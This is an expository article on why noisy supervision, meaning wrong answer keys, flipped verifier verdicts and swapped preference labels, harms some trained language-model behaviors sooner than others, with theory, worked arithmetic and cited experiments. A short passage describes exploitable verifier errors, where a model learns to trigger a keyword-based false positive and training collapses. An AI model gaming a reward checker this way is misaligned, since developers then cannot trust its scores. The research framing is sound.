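# Why noisy supervision breaks some trained behaviors much sooner than others

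## What counts as noise, and how fragility is measured

Supervision is the example answers, preference labels or rewards that developers use to train a language model toward the outputs they want. Some of it is always wrong, because answer keys contain mistakes, annotators misclick, and test suites pass broken programs. These errors harm some trained behaviors more than others. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted the answer keys of a growing share of training problems. A math-trained model from the Qwen family still learned mathematics with 70% of the keys wrong, while related models on graph puzzles degraded at 50%.

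One intended behavior is more fragile than another if it fails at a lower noise rate under the same kind of noise. The noise rate is the fraction of training signals that are wrong. The intended behavior is what the developer wants training to produce, which may differ from what the signal rewards. Graph reasoning may be more fragile than mathematics, but two percentages are not enough to establish this, because signals can be wrong in several different ways and the damage can be assessed in more than one way.

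### Three ways to supervise a model

Post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

In fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. A wrong signal is a bad example, such as a false statement, a program with a bug, or a harmful reply, and the noise rate is the share of examples that are bad. Fine-tuning weights every example equally, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) makes explicit in a comparison of training methods, so bad examples count as much as good ones.

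Preference learning trains on comparisons instead of single examples. An annotator, human or AI, sees two responses to a prompt and picks one. Noise here means swapped pairs, where the worse response is labeled as the better one, and the noise rate is the fraction of pairs that are swapped. The older method fits a separate reward model to the pairs, then trains the language model to score well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate reward model. Its method, DPO, raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. A pair produces a larger update when the model's current ranking contradicts the label. This helps when the labels are correct but is somewhat counterproductive when some are swapped, because once the model has learned the true order, its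 ranking contradicts the swapped labels and those pairs produce the largest updates.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own responses and a verifier, which can be a program, test suite or another model, decides whether each one earns reward. Errors can come from the answer key or from the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of a string-matching verifier that may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Such a flaw has no effect until the model writes a response that triggers it, so a run's noise rate depends partly on what the model writes.

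Many experiments on noisy rewards use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses and the verifier scores them. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight responses are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Each right response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If the verifier also passes one wrong response, all three rewarded responses get about +1.3, including the wrong one. When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

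A KL penalty is a training term that keeps the model close to its starting point by penalizing it when the probabilities it assigns to its own text differ greatly from the starting model's. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), it should prevent language drift, over-optimization of an imperfect reward, and forgetting. A coefficient, usually written β, sets the penalty's strength, and the same β appears in DPO's loss. Some recipes omit the penalty, including the one in *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a math agent with GRPO and leaves the penalty out to encourage exploration. This choice matters when the reward is noisy, because the penalty restrains the model from following a good reward as well as a bad one.

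### False positives, false negatives and J

A false positive is a wrong output that earns reward, and a false negative is a right output that does not. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts; the false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two into Youden's index, a statistic from 1950:

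J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is the share of the true signal that remains despite the noise. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often. When J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than right ones, and Rad and colleagues predict that training makes the model worse.

If a verifier checks 100 right and 100 wrong responses, rejecting 10 of the right ones and accepting 20 of the wrong ones, its J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. It gets 30 of 200 verdicts wrong, a noise rate of 15% counted by response. If the same verifier checks 20 right and 180 wrong responses from a weaker model, J is still 0.7, but the verifier accepts 18 right responses and 36 wrong ones, so two thirds of the rewards go to wrong responses.

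The most common artificial noise flips each verdict with the same probability ε, which gives J = 1 − 2ε, or 0.8 at 10% flips and zero at 50%. Corrupted answer keys lower J less, which helps explain how a model can learn anything when 70% of them are wrong. Rahman and colleagues replaced the true answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. On such a prompt every right response fails, but a wrong response passes only if it matches the false key. If, for illustration, a quarter of wrong responses match, then over all prompts the false-negative rate is 0.70 and the false-positive rate is 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175. J is then still positive, at 0.125, whereas flipping 70% of the verdicts would make it −0.4.

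### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

J is an average, so it does not show the pattern of the mistakes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. The rates of random errors therefore stay the same throughout training. A systematic error depends on a recognizable property of the prompt or response, as when a verifier rejects correct answers in a certain format or accepts any number close enough to the true one. The rates of systematic errors can change during training, because the model may learn to produce or avoid the property.

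An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the model can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues created such errors by making the verifier accept any response that contained a chosen keyword, and they report that training can collapse completely even when the false-positive rate starts very low. Other systematic errors depend on the prompt. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a deployed test suite that persistently accepts wrong programs on particular tasks.

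An experimenter can pick prompts at random and still create a systematic error. Rahman and colleagues did this by having each false key reward the wrong answer that the model already gives most often.

### Reading fragility from a curve

To measure fragility, researchers train the same model several times at increasing noise rates and score each result. The plot of score against noise rate is called a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology. The score has to come from a clean verifier. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) describes a case without one, in which a training reward that checked only the format of answers was reused for validation and showed "accuracy" near 1.0 throughout.

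Raw scores are also misleading when behaviors start at different levels. A better measure is the share of the gain from clean training that survives noise, which is the score under noise minus the starting score, divided by the clean-trained score minus the starting score. Hou's small model started at 18.3% on grade-school math problems and reached 44.4% with a clean verifier. With 10% of the verifier's verdicts flipped, one run reached 42.1%, or 91% of the gain, and a second reached 45.9%, or 106%.

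Researchers can summarize such a curve by its slope at low noise, which is how much of the gain disappears with the first few percent of errors. They can also give the ED50, the noise rate that halves the effect, or the point of collapse, the lowest rate at which none of the gain is left. If the behavior changes sharply around some rate instead of gradually, that rate is a threshold. These measures need not agree. Here are two invented behaviors, with the share of the gain that each keeps:

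| Noise rate | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior A | 100% | 88% | 77% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Behavior B | 100% | 100% | 98% | 92% | 80% | 0% |

A loses 12 points to the first 5% of errors, while B loses nothing. A's ED50 is also lower, at about 28% compared with about 34% for B. By both measures A is more fragile, but at 40% noise A still has a good part of its gain and B has collapsed. A developer whose data is 5% wrong should therefore clean A's data first, while one who doesn't know the error rate and suspects it could be near 40% should worry more about B.

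Real curves are seldom this easy to read. The slope at low noise matters most to anyone with reasonably clean data, but it is the hardest part to measure because the effect is often smaller than the difference between two runs of the same setup (as with Hou's 91% and 106%). Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran three to six repetitions per noise rate on short Python problems. At 20% noise, their average was within one percentage point of the clean result, but the 95% interval ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The loss was about two points at 30% noise and substantial by 40%, so the threshold, if there is one, could be anywhere between those two rates.

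*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) fitted an ED50 for reward models trained on preference pairs, raising the share of pairs with swapped labels. The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the better and the worse response, halved at 16.3% swapped pairs for a model with 86 million parameters and at 32.6% for one with 2 billion. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% swapped pairs. Arithmetic explains part of this difference. Under the standard statistical model of preferences, the best-fitting margin for pairs with a swap rate of ε is ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 at 10%, 0.85 at 30% and zero at 50%. The margin shrinks as the swap rate rises, but it keeps the right sign until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on that sign, so the same reward model looks robust if accuracy is the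 only measure.

### What makes a comparison unfair

"Ten percent noise" may mean that 10% of prompts, responses or preference pairs are corrupted. Plesner and colleagues kept the rate at 10% and changed only what they flipped. When they flipped all the responses to a prompt as a group, Qwen3 8B's best score averaged 0.891, against 0.900 with a clean verifier. When they flipped responses individually, it was 0.864, though from only two runs. Flipping a whole group exactly reverses its advantages, and the nine intact groups in every ten outweigh the reversed one. Individual flips affect more groups, because at a 10% rate a group of eight responses has a 57% chance of containing at least one.

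Starting skill matters just as much, because reinforcement learning can only amplify what a model already does sometimes. With one prompt format, Hou's model answered 0.08% of questions correctly, and 99.4% of groups of eight answers contained no right answer. At that success rate, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about twelve wrong rewards for every right one. A prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then provided a training signal.

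The comparison between mathematics and graph puzzles has a milder form of this problem. Rahman and colleagues selected problems of suitable difficulty for each model, but model size and the amount of training data changed along with the task. Their main models for mathematics were smaller and solved no graph puzzle in 16 attempts, so the team used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on graphs. The largest graph training set had 882 problems, compared with 2,048 for mathematics.

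Training length also affects how fragile a behavior appears. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, though they also lower final accuracy under a fixed budget or a KL penalty. A short run can make a delay look like a failure, so a behavior that needs more training will look more fragile than it is. Reporting the best checkpoint of each run introduces another bias, since a longer run has more chances to reach a high score by luck. Training can also collapse for reasons other than noise. Shah and colleagues trained with accurate rewards and tested four ways of implementing the KL penalty; one made training unstable and another led to collapse.

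Finally, a metric that training barely improves hides damage from noise. Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on graduate-level science questions, where 30% noise seemed harmless because the model scored 0.603, against 0.600 with clean rewards. But the untrained model already scored 0.540, so clean training had added only 0.06 that noise could erase. Egashira and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the difficulty of their arithmetic problems so that models started at roughly 0.2 and reached 0.9 under a clean verifier. The choice of metric can also change the conclusion for the same model and task. In Plesner and colleagues' programming experiment, 40% noise lowered the rate of passing all tests on the first attempt from 0.814 with clean rewards to 0.756, but did not change the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

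A fair test would train one model on two behaviors with equal starting skill and equal amounts of data, apply the same errors at the same rate to both, and score them on comparable scales. Few studies do this. Most vary the noise on a single behavior, so much of the evidence about which behaviors break first comes from comparing results across tasks. Gupta and Joshi compared only the direction and general pattern of effects in the studies they surveyed, because the studies differed too much in models, budgets and reference standards to compare effect sizes. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

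## Theory and small-scale tests of learning from noisy labels

Computer scientists have studied learning from wrong labels since the 1980s, mostly in a simple setting where each input has a yes-or-no label and noise flips every label with the same probability ε. If ε is below one half, the right label is still the more common one, so a learner with enough examples can overcome the errors and find the rule behind the labels. For most rules, the number of examples needed is manageable. For a few, the examples contain enough information to identify the rule, but nobody knows a fast algorithm for finding it.

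### What random errors cost in examples

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, derived the cost by counting disagreements. Suppose a learner has to choose among many candidate rules. With clean labels it can discard any rule that contradicts a single example. With noisy labels this would soon discard the right rule too, so the learner instead picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The right rule disagrees only with flipped labels, at rate ε. A rule that is wrong on a fraction d of inputs disagrees when it is wrong and the label is intact, or when it is right and the label is flipped:

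d(1 − ε) + (1 − d)ε = ε + d(1 − 2ε)

Label noise therefore shrinks the gap between the two rules from d to d(1 − 2ε), where the factor 1 − 2ε is J for symmetric flips. For example, if one rule is always right and the other is wrong on 10% of inputs, a flip rate of 20% changes their error rates against the labels from 0% and 10% to 20% and 26%.

The random error in a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many. At a noise rate of ε, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Compared with clean labels, this means 1.23 times as many examples at 5% noise, 6.25 times at 30% and 100 times at 45%. At 50% the gap is zero, so no number of examples is enough.

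This formula gives one reason why some behaviors are more fragile than others. Suppose one behavior has ten times as many examples as it would need with clean labels, and another has one and a half times as many. Random flips use up the first behavior's surplus at a noise rate of about 34%, and the second's at about 9%. Their dose-response curves would look very different even if the behaviors differed only in the amount of data.

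The guarantee requires label errors to be independent of the input. The error rate may still fluctuate over time. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, proved that such fluctuation does not change which targets can be learned efficiently, as long as the average rate stays below one half. But when the rate varies with the input, a wrong rule can fit the labels better than the right one. Angluin and Laird give an example in which this happens even though only 49.2% of labels are wrong on average. They also cite a proof that an adversary who can corrupt 5% of the examples at will can prevent any learner from reliably reaching 95% accuracy.

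### Parity, where the examples suffice but the time does not

Parity is the sharpest known exception. Each input is a string of n bits, labeled by whether it has an odd number of ones in a hidden subset of the positions. The learner must find this subset. Each clean example gives a linear equation modulo 2, so about n of them are enough to find the subset by Gaussian elimination, which solves equations by adding them together. For n = 100, a computer does this almost instantly.

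A single wrong label can spoil the solution. The learner can try again with a fresh batch and check each candidate subset on further examples, but it needs a batch with no errors at all. With n = 100, a batch of 100 examples is clean with probability 0.37 at 1% noise and 0.006 at 5%:

| Flipped labels | Examples needed, relative to clean labels | Chance that 100 examples are all clean |
|---|---|---|
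| 1% | 1.04 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 1.23 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 0.00003 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

At 5% noise this means about 170 attempts, which is still easy. With 1,000 bits and the same noise rate, however, the learner would need about 2 × 10²² attempts.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003) point out in *Noise-tolerant learning, the parity problem, and the Statistical Query model* that a number of noisy examples proportional to n is enough for the right subset to have the fewest disagreements with the labels. But finding that subset by brute force requires checking all 2ⁿ subsets, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100.

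They also show that elimination fails because adding equations together compounds their errors. If each label is wrong with probability ε, the sum of s labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. At 5% noise, that is 95% for one label, 67% for a sum of ten and 50.001% for a sum of a hundred. Their algorithm draws a huge number of examples to find small groups that isolate one bit of the answer, then takes a vote over many such groups. It runs in time 2^O(n/log n), which they call a small improvement over brute force.

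I found no efficient method published since then in the recent literature, and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (August 2026) still bases a proof on the assumption that none exists. The problem is easier when the hidden subset is small. For a subset of k positions, the best known algorithm takes time nᶜᵏ for a constant c below 1, according to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025). The running time still rises steeply with k, as does the number of possible subsets. A set of 100 positions has 161,700 subsets of three but 17 trillion subsets of ten.

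Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that an internal Anthropic model found new ways for a quantum computer to attack lattice-based encryption, which relies on equations with small numerical errors. This problem is related to learning parity from flipped labels, but the results don't address parity.

### Targets that show up in averages

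Kearns used the statistical query model to explain why parity is so different from most targets. In this model, the learner requests only averages, such as the share of examples in which the first bit is 1 and the label is positive, instead of seeing individual examples. It receives each average with a small error. Kearns proved that any target that is efficiently learnable in this way is also efficiently learnable from randomly flipped labels, at any flip rate below one half.

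The proof works because random flips distort averages predictably. Suppose the first bit is 1 in half of all examples, and 40% of all examples have both a first bit of 1 and a positive label. If noise flips a fraction ε = 0.2 of labels, the measured share is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.34. A learner that knows the noise rate can recover the true share: (0.34 − 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.4. Dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies the sampling error, which produces the squared factor in the number of examples needed. If the learner does not know the rate, it can try many values and keep the rule that agrees best with the labels.

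When a label depends on three hidden bits, a learner can sometimes find them one at a time. This is possible if the label is positive only when all three bits are 1, because each bit is then correlated with the label on its own. With random inputs and 5% noise, 27.5% of labels are positive when a given bit is 1, compared with 5% when it is 0. If the label is instead the parity of the three bits, half of the labels are positive whatever the values of any one or two of them, so the learner finds no pattern unless it considers all three together.

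For parities over all n bits, Kearns calculated that the variance of any average across possible hidden subsets is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺². With 100 bits, the standard deviation is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the differences between subsets are far too small to measure with any realistic dataset.

If a target can be learned from averages over many examples, it can also be learned from noisy labels, but noise tolerance doesn't strictly require this. The algorithm of Blum and colleagues uses noisy labels to efficiently learn parities that depend only on roughly the first log n × log log n bits, which no statistical query learner, limited to averages, can do efficiently. The exception is narrow, though, and Kearns found that practically every other target with a known efficient algorithm could be learned from averages.

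How easily label noise prevents a rule from being learned depends on the form of the labels as well as on the rule. Suppose the labels gave the running parity after each position instead of only the final parity. Whenever a bit is 1, the running parity changes if that position belongs to the hidden subset and stays the same if it does not. If 5% of these labels are flipped at random, a comparison of two neighboring labels is wrong 9.5% of the time, so a majority vote over a modest number of examples is enough to determine separately whether each position belongs to the subset.

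Neural networks also learn largely from averages, since each training step follows the average gradient over a batch of examples. This suggests that noise should do the most damage to behaviors for which getting only part right brings no measurable improvement.

### The same noise on different image tasks

The early experiments with neural networks used systems that are now outdated, but the experimenters knew exactly which labels were wrong, which is an advantage over many later experiments. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* that a network's tolerance of noisy labels depends on how well its structure fits the target. Roughly, the fit is good if each part of the network can learn its part of the target from few examples.

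They tested this with two tasks on the same small photographs. One was the usual task of naming the object, with ten classes. For the other, they placed a pink mark in one of ten locations, and the label was the location. They used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer, and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for local patterns anywhere in the image. Both could learn the location task perfectly from clean labels, but the MLP needed far fewer examples. The noise replaced the labels of a given share of training images with random classes. The table gives test accuracy in percent:

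| Task and network | Lowest noise reported | 50% noise | 80% noise | 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, MLP | 100.0 (no noise) | 99.9 | 97.6 | 86.3 |
| Location, CNN | 100.0 (no noise) | 81.1 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| Object, MLP | 51.8 (20% noise) | 41.0 | 32.5 | 25.6 |
| Object, CNN | 80.9 (20% noise) | 55.7 | 27.5 | 17.1 |

An accuracy of 97.6% is possible with 80% noise because the correct label is still the most common one for each class. Some random replacements happen to be right, so 28% of the images in each class have the correct label, while each of the nine wrong labels gets 8%. A noise rate above one half is therefore much less severe with ten classes than with yes-or-no labels.

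Which of the two tasks is more fragile depends on the network. Chance accuracy is 10%. At 80% noise, the MLP keeps 97% of its above-chance accuracy on locations and about 54% on objects (measured against its score at 20% noise). The CNN keeps almost nothing on locations and about a quarter on objects. The surplus argument offers an explanation. With equal data, the network that needs fewer examples to learn a task has more to spare.

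Raw accuracy only partly supports the hypothesis. The CNN should suit object recognition better, but it is more accurate than the MLP at 20% and 50% noise and less accurate at 80% and 90%. Li and colleagues put more weight on how well a simple linear classifier performs when trained on each network's internal representations, using clean labels for 10% of the data. By this measure, the CNN did better on objects at most noise rates.

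The training method made an even larger difference. All of these networks were trained until they fit nearly every label, including the wrong ones. DivideMix, which treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabeled, raised the CNN's accuracy at 80% noise from 27.5% to 91.2% on objects and from 10.2% to 100% on locations, so the noisy data still contained enough information to learn both tasks. The MLP gained only two points on objects. DivideMix was also erratic. On locations, the MLP fell to chance at 50% noise but scored 99.99% at 80%.

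### Memorizing wrong labels and still learning the rule

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) showed in *To Grok or Not to Grok* that a network can memorize every wrong label in its training data and still learn the underlying rule. Their task was addition modulo 97, in which sums wrap around to zero at 97. They trained a small two-layer network on half of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers, with random answers for 35% of the training examples, and tested it on the other half.

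With no regularization, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training labels, including the wrong ones, and nearly 100% on the unseen pairs. The team then added weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights and so discourages it from storing exceptions. With strong weight decay, training accuracy leveled off near 65% while test accuracy was 100%. The network gave the correct sum even for pairs with wrong training labels. No pair occurs twice in the training data, so the network could not have corrected a wrong label using other labels for the same pair. It had to use the rule that the other examples shared.

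The network mostly used different neurons for the rule and the exceptions. The neurons that implement modular addition have periodic weights, because the sums wrap around like hours on a clock, and the others store individual examples. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons starting with the least periodic, accuracy on the wrong labels fell while test accuracy stayed high. Removing the most periodic neurons first had the opposite effect.

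This tolerance failed when there were too few training pairs or too many wrong labels. The network then memorized everything and did no better than guessing on new pairs. With more data, it tolerated more wrong labels, as the sample-size formula would suggest. With too much weight decay, the network learned the rule and then lost it. Tolerance was also weaker with cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use, than with the squared error used in the main experiments.

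Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested a similar task with much heavier noise. They trained two-layer networks of many sizes on half of all sums modulo 113, with up to about 80% of the training labels wrong. At the highest noise rates, the networks did badly on new pairs. But when the researchers kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, test accuracy became nearly perfect, even at 80% noise. The networks had learned addition, but their memorization of wrong labels had hidden it in the output.

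A low score after a failed training run therefore does not prove that the behavior is absent. This result is less useful for repairing the model, because the frequency filter depends on knowing what a solution to modular addition looks like. The improvement was much smaller when Liu and Lu selected neurons by a general measure of their strength, which does not require that knowledge.

In their experiments, accuracy on wrong labels rose before accuracy on correct ones. This complicates the common advice to stop training early because networks learn the true pattern before they memorize the errors. They attribute the order to training on the full dataset at every step, where a wrongly labeled example can produce a larger update than a correctly labeled one. They saw the same order on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

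Even labels that are always wrong can carry information. In one condition of *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) replaced every MNIST training label with a random incorrect digit. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. To be wrong that consistently, the network must have learned to recognize the right digit and avoid it. When errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, the right label stops being the most common at a noise rate of 90%. Above that rate, more training pushes the network away from the right label.

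### How far this carries over to language models

All of these networks started from random weights and had to learn the rule from the labels. Pretraining usually exposes a language model to many examples of the intended behavior, so post-training may only need to make that behavior more frequent. This should take fewer correct examples, so a larger share of the labels could be wrong before training fails. The noise rates that small networks tolerate are therefore poor estimates of what a language model can tolerate.

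Memorization probably differs too. Liu and Lu made 200,000 passes through their training set, whereas developers typically fine-tune a language model for only a few, so it has much less opportunity to memorize individual errors. Modular addition also has one exact rule, while a request for a summary or advice has many acceptable answers. Liu and Lu acknowledge that their setup leaves out the variability of natural language tasks.

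The distinction between parity and other targets is more likely to carry over, because it concerns what the training signal contains rather than the size of the network. A final-answer check on a long calculation resembles a parity label because every step has to be right, so a nearly correct attempt gets the same score as a hopeless one. A worked solution resembles the running parity because it supervises each step. Random errors should therefore do more harm to long tasks with a single final check than to tasks where partial success is visible, unless the model already completes the long task fairly often. Correct attempts are then common enough to show up in the averages, and the comparison with parity no longer applies.

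## Theory of learning from noisy rewards

The learners described so far received a fixed set of labeled examples. In reinforcement learning, training changes what the model writes next, so an error in the reward can affect the rest of the run. The theory for random errors is fairly complete. It predicts that learning fails at the same error rate for every behavior, but that lower error rates slow the learning of some behaviors much more than others.

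### How errors shrink the gap between right and wrong

A perfect verifier gives right responses a reward of 1 and wrong responses 0, a gap of 1. If the verifier makes random errors, with false-negative rate FN and false-positive rate FP, a right response earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP. The gap in expected reward is then J = 1 − FN − FP.

GRPO next subtracts the group's average reward. In a large group this average is q = FP + Jp, the overall rate at which responses earn reward. On average, what remains is:

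- for a right response, (1 − FN) − q = J(1 − p)
- for a wrong response, FP − q = −Jp

With clean rewards, the values for right and wrong responses would be 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply both by J. For example, if a quarter of responses are right, the clean values are 0.75 and −0.25. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 0.7 and the values shrink to 0.525 and −0.175. Right responses still have a higher value than wrong ones, and the values shrink by the same proportion for easy and hard prompts.

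GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which errors also change, from √(p(1 − p)) to √(q(1 − q)). Some developers use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which skips the division. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proved that random errors shrink Dr. GRPO's average update by a factor of exactly J, whereas in GRPO the change in standard deviation adds a second factor.

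### One threshold for every behavior

Rad and colleagues turned this into a theory of a whole training run. They group a model's possible responses to a prompt into recurring modes. On an algebra problem, one mode might be factoring the equation, another might be using the quadratic formula, and a third might be a familiar sign error. Each mode is either right or wrong, and training moves probability between them. If w is the total share of the wrong modes, its rate of change is

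dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [w(1 − w)]² × C

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The term w(1 − w) appears once because a prompt that the model nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, gives few comparisons between right and wrong responses. It appears again because probabilities close to 0 or 1 move little when the model's underlying scores change.

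The last factor, C, measures how concentrated the probability is within the right modes and within the wrong ones. It is 2 if there is one right mode and one wrong mode, and smaller if there are many. A behavior with many equally common ways to succeed and fail therefore takes longer to learn, whether training is clean or noisy.

All the other factors are positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. When J is positive, the wrong share falls toward zero. When J is zero, the wrong share doesn't systematically change, though it still fluctuates with which responses the model happens to sample. When J is negative, the wrong share rises toward 1. Rad and colleagues describe the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but doesn't change the end result, except on a prompt that the model never answers correctly.

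They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps. They flipped the test results at random. Training used groups of eight responses and no KL penalty, with five runs per setting. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Final accuracy | Share of clean gain |
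|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 73% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 40% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | 8% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | none |

The theory correctly predicts where learning changes direction, but it predicts the speed less well. At J = −0.1, the decline should begin at less than a tenth of the speed of clean learning, yet the model lost nearly all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer responses. Their software gave no reward to responses over the length limit, which would add false negatives and lower J further.

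The runs were also too short to confirm that noisy training eventually catches up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. (Experiments with longer training and different models bear on it more directly.)

The threshold at J = 0 does not depend on the task, the number of modes or the model's starting skill. If only random errors mattered and training could continue indefinitely, every behavior would fail at the same noise rate. Differences in fragility must therefore come from the speed of learning or from something this idealized picture omits.

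### Why rare behaviors lose more speed

The two runs at J = 0.3 show that J alone does not determine speed. Rad and colleagues connect the difference between the runs to their formulas for late training, in which wrong responses disappear faster when there are no false negatives. Those formulas would favor the run with only false positives, but that run did worse. Both runs also ended at about 15% accuracy, far from that late stage.

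The standard deviation offers a better explanation. According to El Mansouri and colleagues' result, noisy GRPO with large groups learns at the following fraction of its clean speed:

J × √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) )

This is also the correlation between being right and earning reward. The percentages below follow from the formula but do not appear in the paper. J is 0.9 in every column.

| Share of responses that are right | 5% errors of each type | 10% false positives only | 10% false negatives only |
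|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 9% | 95% |
| 1% | 38% | 29% | 95% |
| 10% | 78% | 69% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 78% | 94% | 69% |
| 99% | 38% | 95% | 29% |

To check one entry, take p = 0.01 with 5% errors of each type. The reward rate is q = 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059, and the standard deviation is 0.236, compared with 0.099 for clean rewards. The fraction is therefore 0.9 × 0.099/0.236, or 38%.

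When right responses are rare, the standard deviation of the noise-free rewards is small, and dividing by it gives each success a large boost. False positives raise the standard deviation and remove most of this boost. False negatives barely matter at this stage, because rewards stay rare and every reward still goes to a right response. Near the end of training, the roles reverse. Rewards are common, and false negatives make the last few wrong responses hard to tell from rejected right ones.

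A verifier with a given J can therefore be good enough for one behavior and poor for another. A developer can also change which case applies, for example by changing the prompt format. Hou's two formats had success rates of 0.08% and 18.3%. With 5% errors of each type, the formula gives remaining speeds of 12% and 85%, respectively.

The formula assumes groups large enough to estimate the average and standard deviation accurately, but real groups often have only eight or so responses. At p = 0.01, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response, so even clean training gets little of the boost. When the calculation is repeated for groups of eight, the same 5% errors reduce the average speed only to 84%.

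The errors then do damage by making the updates more random. With clean rewards, 8% of these groups produce an update. With errors, 39% do, and about five in six rewards go to wrong responses. The extra updates largely cancel on average, but each one pushes the model in an arbitrary direction. The ratio of useful signal to this random movement is again about 38% of its level with clean rewards.

Rad and colleagues' results allow a rough test. Their noisy runs with positive J kept 73%, 40% and 23% of the clean gain, in the order of the table. For a starting accuracy of 12.8%, the large-group formula gives initial speeds of 52%, 52% and 23%. It correctly predicts that false positives are more harmful at J = 0.3, but it gives the first two runs the same speed. The calculation for groups of eight gives 61%, 33% and 27%, which is the right order. False negatives are more harmful in small groups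 because rejecting 70% of right responses raises the share of groups with no reward from 33% to 73%. A closer match would be surprising, since 12.8% is an average over easy and hard problems and the speeds change during training.

### A fixed budget turns delay into loss

When the number of training steps is fixed, a delay in learning lowers the final score. The size of the drop depends heavily on how common the behavior is at the start, because rare behaviors are learned slowly even with clean rewards. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the speed of learning with clean rewards is proportional to [p(1 − p)] to the power 1.5, where p is the fraction of responses that are right. Learning is fastest when half the responses are right, and about 127 times slower when 1% are. A behavior that starts out rare therefore improves little for most of the run, then improves quickly.

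Solving the equation for two starting points shows what this does. The example assumes large groups, one right mode and one wrong mode, a constant learning rate and 5% errors of each type:

| Starting share of right responses | Share when clean training reaches 50% | Steps needed to reach 50%, relative to clean training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 1.13 |
| 1% | 3% | 1.7 |

The verifier, the error rates and the number of steps relative to clean training are the same for both behaviors, and 70% more training would bring the second behavior to 50% as well. The second behavior is therefore delayed, although it looks as if it had failed completely while the first looks robust. A learning curve still rising at the end of the run would be a sign of this kind of delay.

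A typical run would show a smaller effect than these numbers. Typical runs use smaller groups, and the equation treats each prompt separately, whereas a language model that improves on one prompt usually improves on similar ones. The general pattern should hold wherever a model learns a behavior slowly at first and then quickly.

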